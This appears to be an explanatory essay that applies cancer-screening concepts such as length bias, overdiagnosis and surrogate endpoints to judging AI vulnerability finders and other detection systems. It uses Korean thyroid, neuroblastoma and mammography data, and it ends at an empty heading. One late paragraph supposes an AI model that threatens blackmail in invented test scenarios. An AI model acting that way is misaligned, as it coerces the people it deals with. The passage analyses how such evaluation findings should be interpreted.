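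Cancers that appear between screening rounds after an all-clear are called interval cancers. Marcus (2019), in *Assessment of cancer screening*, illustrates them with three imaginary people who have yearly scans and whose tumours all become detectable six months after the first scan. Mike's tumour causes symptoms in month nine, before any scan could have found it. Molly's has caused no symptoms by month 12, when a scan detects it. The same scan misses Mary's, but her tumour grows slowly enough for the next scan to find it a year later. Periodic checks therefore have more chances to find slow problems than fast ones.

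In the numerical example with yearly checks, 110 of the 120 short problems that begin each year surface between checks. A list of what the checks found would omit those 110.

### How follow-up changes sensitivity

To calculate a system's sensitivity, researchers need to count the cases it missed. Since most people with a negative test never have a more definitive one, researchers usually wait to see who falls ill. *Estimating cancer screening sensitivity and specificity* calls this waiting time the accuracy assessment interval and describes how its length can bias the result.

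The effect can be very large. Suppose the first check in the example catches 90% of the problems present, or 216 of 240, and nobody checks again. After one month, only two of the missed problems have surfaced, so the check seems to have caught 216 of 218, or 99%. After 12 months, 13 of the missed problems have surfaced, along with 110 short ones that did not exist on the day of the check. If researchers count all of these as misses, the same check appears to have a sensitivity of 216 out of 339, or 64%.

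Better record-keeping would not fully solve this, because a missed case and a new one can look alike. Marcus describes a woman who gets a clear lung scan and, three months later, a diagnosis of lung cancer. Her tumour may have been visible on the day of the scan, or it may have grown very quickly afterwards.

Statistical models can also fail to distinguish a sensitive test and fast-growing tumours from a less sensitive test and slow-growing ones, because once a scan has found a tumour, nobody can observe how much longer it would have remained without symptoms. *How well can sensitivity and sojourn time be estimated* (2020) simulated a screening programme in which tumours stayed detectable for 2.5 years on average, and one of its estimates of that average was 2.2 years.

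### Why AI tools find old flaws

Running an AI vulnerability finder on an established program resembles a first round of screening. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos made headlines by finding old bugs in the OpenBSD and FreeBSD operating systems and the FFmpeg video software. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from the security group Cisco Talos, describes AI tools working through a backlog of code that is sometimes decades old.

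Such finds are impressive, since human experts had missed the flaws for years. They also show that there were many old flaws, but they are little evidence of how quickly anyone catches new ones. In the numerical example, the average problem found at the first check is 11.0 months old. If developers became twice as quick to notice the short problems, so that these lasted only half a month, the average age of the finds would rise slightly, to 11.3 months.

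Researchers have measured how long flaws survive by tracing each one back through a project's history to the change that introduced it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) did this for 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Technical University of Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* gives the average lifetime as about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *Security bug lifetime* (kees, 2016) gives about five years for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* examined another large set of flaws, half of which went unfixed for more than a year.

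These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, so the true lifetimes may be longer. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the flaws fixed in a given year were getting older on average, partly because the code was getting older. Clearing out a stock of old flaws would also raise the average, so the increase does not necessarily mean that developers were becoming slower. Fuzzers, the earlier generation of automatic bug finders, had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of the memory-related flaws they are good at finding.

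A fairer test of AI tools would group flaws by when developers introduced them. For example, researchers could count the flaws introduced in January 2026 and found within six months, then do the same for January 2024. Both groups need equal follow-up for the same reason as in cancer screening. If people now find new flaws sooner, the 2026 count should be higher for a similar amount of new code. Researchers would also have to report search effort, since more searching can raise the count too.

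The medical analogy is weaker when it comes to danger. A slow tumour is usually milder, but a flaw may last for years simply because nobody looked. Some old flaws are in code that hardly anyone runs, but others are in code that nearly everyone runs, such as the Log4j library, whose flaw attackers exploited successfully before Mythos existed. An old flaw can also become more dangerous when attackers acquire better tools, whereas a better scanner doesn't make a tumour grow faster. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that would give an attacker greater control of a machine.

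### Is the stock running out?

If AI tools are mostly clearing a backlog, the number of finds should eventually fall. So far it has mainly risen. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that each release of the Linux kernel from version 6.9 to 6.19 had around 500 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). The count reached about 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones, and the vast majority were low priority or affected obsolete drivers and features. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes the rise to more thorough searching of some 40 million lines of code accumulated over 35 years, not to the code getting worse.

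Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Dontje expects the surge to level off, and argues that most of the new finds come from old code in large, well-known products, of which there is a limited amount. Earlier discoveries of whole new classes of bug also produced spikes, which may be a precedent. The prediction depends on developers fixing the historical backlog and building AI checks into the writing of new code. Those checks would also reduce length bias, because a check on every change examines each flaw when it enters the program, however long it would otherwise have lasted.

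There are two reasons for caution. Programmers keep adding code, which introduces new flaws while people fix the old ones. What counts as detectable also depends on the tool. Marcus points out that some lung tumours are detectable by CT but not by chest X-ray. Similarly, a stronger AI model can find old flaws that its predecessor could not detect, so the next check is in effect a new first round.

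Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes Torvalds, who created Linux, passing on a claim in November 2026 from the lead developer of bpf, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs. The developer had said that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point and said only that the tide "may" be starting to turn. Even if the claim is right, it concerns the queue of reported flaws waiting for a fix. That queue can shrink because developers are working faster, while many flaws remain undiscovered.

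Duplicate reports might offer a better clue to how many flaws remain. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that Torvalds complained in May of "enormous duplication" among AI bug reports. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and the same method could be tried on flaws. Suppose one tool finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same. The first tool found half of the second tool's flaws, so it may have found half of all flaws. There would then be 200 in total, with 60 still unknown. But this assumes that the tools search independently. If both find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, the estimate will be too low.

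The most direct evidence would come from scanning the same program repeatedly with the same model, instructions and computing budget. If a second scan ran immediately, before anyone had changed the code, any new flaws it found would be ones the first had missed, so it would help to measure the tool's sensitivity. A later scan, after developers had fixed every known flaw, would show whether the stock of flaws was shrinking. If it was, the scan would find few flaws, and most would have been introduced since the previous scan. If the scan found many more old flaws, that would mean the earlier scans had missed much of the stock.

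Mozilla's Firefox browser comes closest to a public series of this kind. Version 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. GPT-6 Cyber has found another 81 since then, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Version 159, released in October, contained 167 security fixes, which TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) links to OpenAI's tools.

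The falling numbers are consistent with depletion but do not establish it, because the model changed and the effort may have changed too. The 81 flaws show that Mythos had not found everything. None of these figures separates the flaws already in Firefox in April from those added since. The work has not subsided either. 何 reports that security fixes now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier.

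A second scan found more bugs in a smaller project, radare2, a software analysis tool with more than a million lines of code. Early in 2026 its maintainer, the programmer pancake, fixed all the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak had found. In the autumn Anthropic's scanner reported 372 more, and pancake found no false positives among them. Daybreak had evidently not come close to finding every bug, but because the second scan used a different scanner, its result cannot show how many remain. Running Anthropic's scanner again after pancake has fixed all 372 would be more informative.

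## Overdiagnosis: real problems that would never have caused harm

Periodic checks find a disproportionate share of problems that develop slowly, and some develop so slowly that they never cause harm. Detecting one of these is overdiagnosis. *Evidence categories in systematic assessment of cancer overdiagnosis* (Barchuk, Nordlund and colleagues, 2025) defines cancer overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a malignant tumour that would never have led to symptoms, death or any other ill effect if it had gone undetected.

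A tumour is overdiagnosed if it would never have progressed, or if the patient would have died of something else before it caused harm. A tumour that would kill a woman of 50 may never harm a woman of 85 with a failing heart. Whether a case is overdiagnosed therefore depends on how long the patient would otherwise live as well as on the tumour, and a pathologist cannot determine that by examining the tumour alone.

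### False positives, overtreatment and stage migration

Further testing can expose a false positive, but not overdiagnosis. If a scan shows a shadow and a biopsy finds no cancer, the scan result was a false positive. An overdiagnosed tumour is cancer, so a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. A more accurate test produces fewer false positives, but it may produce more overdiagnosis if it detects smaller tumours.

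Researchers do not always distinguish overdiagnosis from false positives. *Quantifying machine learning-induced overdiagnosis in sepsis* (Fedyukova, Pires and Capurro, 2021) introduces overdiagnosis partly by citing false positives from a study in which 30.2% of participants diagnosed with asthma did not have it.

Overtreatment is acting on a detection in a way that uses resources or causes harm without any benefit. It often follows overdiagnosis, but each can occur without the other. In active surveillance, doctors monitor a small tumour and treat it only if it progresses, which can spare an overdiagnosed patient an operation. A surgeon may also remove the whole thyroid gland from a patient with a dangerous tumour when removing half would have been enough.

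Survival figures can also improve because doctors have changed how they classify patients. Suppose a new scanner reveals tiny areas of spread in 20 patients whose cancers doctors would previously have called localised. These patients move from the "localised" group, where they were sicker than average, to the "spread" group, where they are healthier than average. If 10 of the 20 survive, the figures change as follows.

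| Group | Survivors with the old scanner | Survivors with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Localised cancer | 80 of 100 (80%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| Cancer that has spread | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| All patients | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Survival rises in both groups although nobody lives longer. Epidemiologists call this stage migration. It involves no overdiagnosis, because the number of patients stays the same.

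Widening the definition of a disease adds patients. Fedyukova and colleagues call this overdefinition, as distinct from overdetection, in which doctors find more mild abnormalities under an unchanged definition. By analogy, a company that broadens its definition of a harmful request will block more requests, and the average blocked request will be less serious, even if the company prevents no additional harm.

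### How harmless cases raise survival

Harmless cases may explain much of the rise in survival in Taiwan, and the effect can be larger still. If screening adds 2,000 harmless cases to 1,000 cancers with a five-year survival rate of 40%, the rate doubles to 80%, but the same 600 people die. In general:

survival rate = 1 − deaths / (dangerous cases + harmless cases)

If screening finds enough harmless tumours, the survival rate can approach 100% even if no deaths are prevented. Longer follow-up helps with lead time but not with overdiagnosis. If screening only brings diagnosis forward by three years, a ten-year survival rate will count many of the deaths that a five-year rate misses. Harmless tumours do not kill the patient in either period, so they inflate both rates.

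The same arithmetic could make a monitoring system look better than it is. If 600 of the 1,000 intrusions that a company confirms each year end in a loss, the loss rate is 60%. A new monitor that finds another 2,000 real but harmless intrusions a year would cut this rate to 20%, but the company would still suffer 600 losses a year.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover the thyroid, but many people had cheap ultrasound scans of the neck at the same time. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014) that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while mortality stayed stable.

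*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that new cases rose from 15,943 in 2006 to 44,174 in 2012, then fell to 25,165 in 2015 after doctors and the press had warned about overdiagnosis. Throughout this period, between 300 and 400 people died of thyroid cancer each year.

Income data count against the idea that thyroid cancer was becoming more common and that early surgery was preventing the extra deaths. In 2012, the richest fifth of Koreans had 148 diagnoses per 100,000 people and the poorest fifth had 85, and the richest were about twice as likely to have been screened. Yet death rates were highest among the poorest. Lung cancer and stroke, which Kang and colleagues used for comparison because doctors seldom overdiagnose them, were both less common and less deadly among the rich.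 The most natural explanation for the extra thyroid cancer diagnoses among richer people is that they had more scans, not more dangerous disease.

About 93% of the thyroid cancer patients had surgery. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes the article by Ahn and colleagues, which reports that most patients need thyroid hormone for life. Among more than 15,000 who had operations, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a failure of the glands that regulate calcium, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. In 2013 Kang and colleagues counted 7,694 patients with such complications more than a month after surgery, compared with 379 deaths from the cancer.

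The fall in diagnoses offers another test, because with fewer harmless cases in the total, the death rate among patients should have risen even if the same number of people died. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, grouped 434,228 patients by year of diagnosis. Deaths from thyroid cancer fell from 1.94 per 1,000 patients a year among those diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018.

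That explains only part of the increase. The rate of diagnosis fell by about 45% from its peak, so removing harmless cases could multiply the death rate among diagnosed patients by about 1.8, but that death rate rose by a factor of 3.6. Shorter follow-up of recent patients may account for some of the rest. Kim and colleagues had records only to the end of 2019, and patients with the most advanced cancers tend to die soon after diagnosis, which raises the yearly death rate for the latest groups. However, deaths within one year of diagnosis also became more common after 2014, and Kim and colleagues suspect that doctors may now be overlooking some high-risk patients. Thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population were still declining in the late 2010s, so any such harm has been too small to reverse the national trend.

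Thyroid cancer shows a similar pattern. American diagnoses rose from 5.0 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 14.1 in 2019, while mortality was 0.5 per 100,000 in both years, according to CancerNetwork's *Aggressive thyroid screening treatment not associated with higher survival*. The review *Beyond Overdiagnosis* reports that no randomised trial has confirmed that screening for thyroid cancer works. It also considers obesity and environmental exposure as possible causes of the worldwide rise in diagnoses.

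### Neuroblastoma in infants

The evidence on neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of the nervous system, is stronger because researchers compared screened children with unscreened ones. The tumour usually leaves chemical traces in urine, so testing is easy. Children diagnosed before 18 months have an excellent prognosis, which made early detection look promising. Japan began screening in the 1970s, and early results suggested survival had improved. But some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment, and finding them artificially raises the survival rate (Woods, 2021, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*).

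Between 1989 and 1994, researchers offered tumour screening to all infants in Quebec at three weeks and six months of age, and compared the results with regions that had no screening. Doctors diagnosed 118 cases in Quebec, compared with an expected 54.5. The number of cases after the first birthday did not fall, as it should have if the additional tumours had been dangerous ones caught early. Mortality did not fall either.

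A German trial tested children at the age of one, in case the earlier programmes had screened too soon. It offered screening in six states and used the other ten as controls. *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) reports 13.4 cases per 100,000 births in the screened states and 9.3 in the others. The increase was confined to the less advanced stages, and stage 4 disease did not become rarer. Woods gives final mortality figures of 3.5 and 3.8 deaths per 100,000 births, a difference that chance could easily explain.

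Screening found neuroblastoma in 149 of the 1,476,000 German children who took the test, and three of the 149 died of treatment complications, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*. The trial's first report, *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (2002), estimated that about 7 children per 100,000 were overdiagnosed, which would be about 100 of the 149.

Woods explains that screening failed to save lives because most of the tumours it found would have disappeared or responded to mild treatment, while the dangerous ones grew too fast for the test to catch, left no trace in urine or resisted treatment even when small. Japan had extended its programme nationwide in 1984, but findings there about its effectiveness were inconsistent. *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality Before and After the Cessation of National Mass Screening in Japan* reports that the government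 halted it in 2003. Woods also cites an estimate that the United States and Canada spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment and another 5,000 a false positive by not adopting screening between 1989 and 2002.

### Breast cancer and the two ways of estimating overdiagnosis

Estimates of breast cancer overdiagnosis range from 0% to 54%, according to *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022). Some of this variation comes from the denominator, since a study may divide the overdiagnosed cases by all breast cancers or only by those that screening found. Much of the rest comes from differences in method.

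The excess-incidence method compares the number of diagnoses in screened and unscreened populations and treats the surplus as overdiagnosis. Its main weakness is that screening creates a temporary surplus even when every cancer is dangerous. Suppose 100 cancers a year cause symptoms in each of two similar towns, and one town starts a screening programme that finds every cancer exactly three years early. After ten years, the screened town has recorded 1,300 cancers and the other 1,000, because screening has already found the cancers that would have caused symptoms in the next three years. If screening then stops, the screened town records no new cancers for three years, and the other town's total catches up. A researcher who stopped counting after ten years would report a surplus of 30%, all of it due to lead time.

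The method also requires a comparable unscreened population, which is hard to find once screening is widespread. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) used data from a country where only 20% of people had long had access to an organised programme. It estimated overdiagnosis at 35% among women aged 50 to 69, before adjusting for differences between regions and other trends.

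Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues (2022), in *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme*, applied the same principle to England with longer follow-up. They compared the screening histories of 57,493 women with breast cancer and 105,653 women of the same age and area. In the year after a screen, the odds of a diagnosis were 2.34 times those of unscreened women. In the second year they were 0.40 times as high, because screening had already found many of the cancers due to appear. After about seven years the difference had disappeared. They then added up the expected diagnoses by age 77 for a woman screened every three years from 50 to 70, and concluded that 3.7% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, with a margin of error from 0.8% to 17.4%.

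That result depends on a small correction. Women who choose to attend screening may have a higher risk of breast cancer to begin with. More than nine years after their last screen, their odds of a diagnosis were still 5% above those of unscreened women. Screening could hardly be responsible after so long, so Blyuss and colleagues divided all their odds by 1.05. Without this correction, the estimate would have been 9.5%. The 5% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from 1% below to 11% above, and a correction near the top of that range would eliminate the surplus. The paper's year-by-year figures also don't quite match its total. They add up to a surplus of 225 cancers per 100,000 women, not the 261 behind the 3.7%, and would give about 3.2%.

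The other approach, the lead-time method, models the detectable period. Ryser and colleagues used records of 82,677 mammograms and 718 cancers among 35,986 American women. They estimated the rate of new tumours, the share that never progress, the sensitivity of the test and the mean sojourn time by finding the values that best fit when cancers appeared, both at screenings and between them. They then used life tables, which give the risk of death at each age, to calculate how many women would have died of something else before their tumours caused symptoms.

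A simplified version shows how the second step works. Let m be the chance per year that a woman dies of another cause, and let λ be one divided by the mean sojourn time. If both risks are constant:

chance that she dies before symptoms appear = m / (m + λ)

Ryser and colleagues estimate a mean sojourn time of 6.6 years, which makes λ about 0.15. If 2% of women her age die of other causes each year, the chance is 0.02 / 0.17, or about 12%. In the full model, which also allows for the rising risk of death as women age, this kind of overdiagnosis accounts for 3.1% of the cancers found at a first screen at 50 and 18.1% of those found at a last screen at 74.

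Ryser and colleagues estimate that 15.4% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed (uncertainty range 9.4% to 26.5%) when women have a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74. Cancers in women who would have died of something else first account for 9.3 percentage points, and tumours that would never have progressed account for the other 6.1. The second figure is very uncertain (range 0.2 to 20.1) because different combinations of sojourn time and the share of harmless tumours can fit the same records almost equally well. When the researchers assumed that every tumour progresses, the total fell to 10.9%.

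Excess-incidence studies usually give much higher estimates than lead-time models, and Ryser and colleagues attribute the difference to inflation in the excess-incidence estimates. The English study is an exception. It used excess incidence but reached a lower figure than the American model. Its long follow-up removed much of the temporary surplus, and its correction for self-selection removed most of the rest. The English programme also stops screening at an age four years younger, and overdiagnosis rises with age. The two margins of error overlap between 9.4% and 17.4%, so the results are closer than the headline figures suggest.

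Randomised trials avoid self-selection, but some people assigned to testing skip it and some in the control group get tested elsewhere. Barchuk and colleagues describe a Finnish trial of prostate screening in which correcting for this raised the estimates from 165 to 324 extra diagnoses and from 8 to 14 prevented deaths per 10,000 men.

Screening can cause overdiagnosis and still have a real benefit, as in the prostate figures. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimates that screening overdiagnoses 1.25 women for each breast cancer death it prevents by age 85. It also cites a more favourable Danish report, in which screening prevented two or three deaths for each overdiagnosed woman. Neuroblastoma screening also caused overdiagnosis, but it did not measurably reduce deaths.

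### Why nobody can point to an overdiagnosed case

All these estimates concern groups. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe what it would have done. If the patient is well ten years later, the operation may have saved her life, or the tumour may never have threatened it. Her medical record would look the same either way, so an overdiagnosed patient looks like a success of screening, and she has every reason to believe that the operation saved her.

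Doctors can learn about overdiagnosis from untreated tumours. Barchuk and colleagues cite American records of patients who received no specific treatment for cancers diagnosed between 2004 and 2013. Five years after diagnosis, 86% of those with prostate cancer were alive, as were 58% of those with breast cancer and 20% of those with lung cancer. But five years is too short to show that a tumour is harmless, and untreated patients may differ from treated ones.

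Autopsies provide firmer evidence, because a small tumour found in someone who died of a heart attack clearly did not kill them. A Finnish autopsy study suggested in 1985, long before the surge in Korea, that many people have small thyroid tumours. These tumours were not overdiagnosed, since nobody had found them while the person was alive, but they show how many people a sensitive enough scan could have turned into patients.

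A reviewer who tests a detection system one case at a time can check whether a flagged tumour is cancer and remove the false positives from the count. Overdiagnosed cases cannot be removed this way, because identifying them requires a comparison with people, or systems, that went without the detection.

### Training a model on pathologists' labels

Developers often train diagnostic models on images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer". Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that such a model learns the pathologists' threshold for calling something cancer. If pathologists label many harmless growths as cancer, a model that copies them perfectly will too, and a test against their labels will count each of those diagnoses as correct.

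The underlying problem is the lack of a gold standard, a reference test that establishes the correct diagnosis. Adamson told Cancerworld that machine learning does not solve this. Patients need to know whether a growth will cause symptoms or death, but a pathologist sees it at a single moment. Health Imaging quotes Adamson and Welch's prediction that machine diagnoses of early cancer will be "more consistent and more replicable" than human ones. Consistency is useful, but it does not ensure that the threshold for diagnosing cancer is correct.

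In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch propose training models to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer. They point out that when pathologists disagree about an early tumour, the patient has more reason for optimism than when they all call it obvious cancer. A final yes-or-no label leaves out this disagreement, so a model trained only on such labels cannot learn from it. Developers could preserve the disagreement by having several pathologists label each image and recording how they voted.

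Training a model on what later happened to patients does not avoid the problem, because doctors treat most of the people they diagnose. The model could learn which treated patients survived, but not which of them needed treatment. The argument probably extends to other detection systems whose training labels come from human judgement. For example, a safety classifier trained on reviewers' opinions of which requests are harmful would learn the reviewers' threshold, whether or not the requests they marked ever led to harm.

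### An attempt to measure overdiagnosis during development

Fedyukova and colleagues tried to estimate, before any hospital used a model, how much overdiagnosis it might cause. They worry that fast, cheap diagnostic tools will encourage doctors to test more people, including healthier ones. They chose sepsis as a test case because it runs its course within a hospital stay, so researchers don't need to wait decades for the outcome.

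Their data covered 39,216 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, 1,988 of them with sepsis. They trained a model on the first 24 hours of each stay and kept only the patients it had classified correctly, which excluded false positives. They listed the treatments and tests each patient received, in order, and used an algorithm to sort 1,421 of these sequences into 24 groups. They then looked for patients with sepsis in groups made up mostly of patients without it. In two such groups, the patients with and without sepsis did not differ significantly in death rate or in the severity of their organ failure. The researchers classed the 29 patients with sepsis in those two groups, 4.3% of the 680 sepsis patients in the analysis, as possibly overdiagnosed.

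The method identifies candidates, but it cannot show that any of the 29 would have been fine without treatment. Many of the recorded events were doses of antibiotics or drugs to raise blood pressure, so some of these patients may have done well because doctors treated their sepsis. Fedyukova and colleagues acknowledge that they had few measures of how well treatment worked. With only 29 patients split between two groups, a substantial difference in death rates could also easily fail to reach statistical significance. The hospital had not used the model, so the 4.3% reflects the official definition of sepsis and the care patients received at the time, not any effect of the model.

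The idea may still be useful as an early warning. If a new model flagged many patients whose care and outcomes resembled those of people without the disease, its developers would know which cases to examine before releasing it. A trial that showed the flags to some doctors and hid them from others could then test whether those patients benefited from being flagged.

### Three hard cases

Applying the definition to software and AI models requires choices that doctors seldom face. The first is how to classify a real flaw in code that no attacker can reach. Suppose a program includes a library with a memory error, but never calls the faulty function. If a vulnerability finder reports "this function contains an error", the report is correct and the finding is overdiagnosis. If it instead reports "an attacker can take over this program", the finding is a false positive. Anyone counting overdiagnoses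 and false positives therefore has to decide in advance what a flag means.

Whether a flaw would ever cause harm also depends on where the code runs. Another program may use the same library and call the faulty function, just as the same tumour may be harmless in one patient and deadly in another. Developers may also start calling the function later. A flaw is overdiagnosed only if it stays unreachable for as long as the program is in use.

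Some flaws become dangerous only when attackers improve. Such a flaw may look harmless today because exploiting it takes more skill than any attacker has. But finding it is overdiagnosis only if it would never have caused harm before people stopped using the software, just as finding a tumour is overdiagnosis only if the patient would have died of something else before it caused harm. The formula for breast cancer can be adapted to this case. If r is the yearly chance that the software is retired and a is the yearly chance that attackers become able to exploit the flaw and do so, the chance that it never causes harm is r / (r + a).

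With r at 10% and a at 2%, about 83% of such flaws would never cause harm. If better AI tools raised a to 20%, the share would fall to 33%, although the flaws had not changed. An estimate of overdiagnosis based on past attacks could therefore go out of date quickly. Estimating r and a for an actual product would require data on how often attackers use known flaws.

The last case is a bad behaviour that an AI model shows only in artificial tests. Suppose a model threatens to reveal a secret in a scenario that testers invented, but never does so in ordinary use. If the scenario effectively ordered the model to play a blackmailer, the test may be no evidence of how the model would otherwise behave, and a claim to have found a dangerous tendency would be a false positive. If the tendency is real but the conditions that trigger it never arise outside the test, the finding is overdiagnosis.

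Conditions that seem artificial may still arise when a model has many users. A trigger that occurs once in ten million conversations would occur ten times a day in a model that handles 100 million conversations daily. If even one of those led to harm, the finding would not be overdiagnosis. Unlike doctors, developers can correct one copy of a model and leave an identical copy alone for comparison. But the comparison can show what would have happened without the correction only if the uncorrected copy is used under real conditions, and the more dangerous the behaviour looks, the less willing developers should be to allow that.

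## Surrogate endpoints: when a stand-in measure misleads

Researchers could settle many arguments about lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis by counting outcomes, but outcomes can take years to appear. Many evaluations therefore use surrogate endpoints, which are quicker or easier to observe, such as the number of cancers a screening program finds and how far they have spread. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, say surrogates have long been used because people want faster access to treatment, and add that surrogates also let companies run smaller, quicker and cheaper trials.

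A surrogate endpoint can make a trial much smaller. In the 1990s researchers were testing whether the drug finasteride could prevent prostate cancer. Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that the trial might have needed more than 50,000 men to show a reduction in deaths or symptomatic disease. Counting cancers found on biopsy instead cut that number to about a third. But about 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, while only 9% develop symptoms and fewer than 3% die of it. The drug could therefore have prevented many of the cancers found on biopsy without preventing any deaths.

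### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. A measure qualifies only if it correctly shows whether the treatment affects the outcome at all, which means the treatment must change both the measure and the outcome, or neither.

A surrogate can stand in for the outcome if it meets two main conditions. It must help predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. To check the second condition, researchers compare treated and untreated people who have the same surrogate result. If one group still dies at a higher rate, the treatment has an effect that the surrogate doesn't capture.

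In symbols, let λ(t) be the death rate at time t among people still alive, S(t) a person's surrogate results up to that time, and Z the group to which the trial assigned them. The conditions are:

λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The first line means that the group makes no difference to the death rate once the surrogate is known, and the second means that the surrogate does make a difference. Prentice adds a technical condition to rule out changes in the surrogate whose effects on average risk cancel out exactly.

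Suppose that 4% of unscreened people and 3% of screened people receive a late-stage cancer diagnosis. Half of those with a late-stage diagnosis die of cancer, as do 1% of everyone else. The cancer death rate is then 2.96% in the unscreened group and 2.47% in the screened group, and late-stage diagnoses are a valid surrogate. But screening tends to find slow tumours, so the late-stage cancers that remain in the screened group may be unusually aggressive. If 65% of those patients die, the screened group's death rate is 2.92%, almost the same as the unscreened group's, even though it has a quarter fewer late-stage diagnoses.

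Prentice examines a similar case, the use of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in mammography trials. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened.

A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but not when comparing cholesterol drugs. By the same reasoning, a detection rate that predicts outcomes for one AI system may not predict them for another that finds different kinds of problem.

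Few surrogates meet these criteria. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard "very high, and probably unrealistic", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Checking them also requires the outcome data that the surrogate was meant to replace. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies a version to multiple sclerosis in which the treatment's effect on the outcome must become statistically insignificant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small trial could pass that test because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect.

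Newer methods compare many trials. Weir and Taylor describe a statistic, the trial-level R², that measures how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate correlates with its effect on the outcome across trials. If it is close to 1, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome well. They also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which researchers could conclude that the outcome would improve too. Both methods need a collection of finished trials that measured outcomes, which few AI detection systems have.

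### Why correlation is not enough

People who develop certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are much more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the irregular beats to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three such drugs for patients with dangerous or severe symptoms, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them. Fleming and DeMets describe a later trial that compared two of the drugs with placebo and counted deaths. In that trial, 63 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 in the matching placebo group. The drugs killed people even though they suppressed irregular beats that did predict death.

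A surrogate can fail even when it is strongly correlated with the outcome. Fleming and DeMets describe several ways this happens:

- **The surrogate is not on the causal path.** Smokers with stained fingers have a high risk of lung cancer, but washing off the stain does not lower it.
- **The surrogate captures only one of several paths.** A treatment may block one route from the disease to death while leaving the others open.
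- **The treatment causes harm by another route.** This harm may have nothing to do with the disease, so the surrogate cannot register it.

A surrogate can also miss a real benefit if the treatment works through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate. Researchers often cannot tell which explanation applies. Fleming and DeMets consider several explanations plausible for the heart drugs, but can only speculate.

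Their cholesterol figures show harm by another route more clearly. Across 50 trials of diets, drugs and hormones, treatment lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. In a trial of the drug simvastatin, however, treatment lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. This difference between simvastatin and the other treatments taken together fits Prentice's warning about changing treatments.

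### Polyp detectors in colonoscopy

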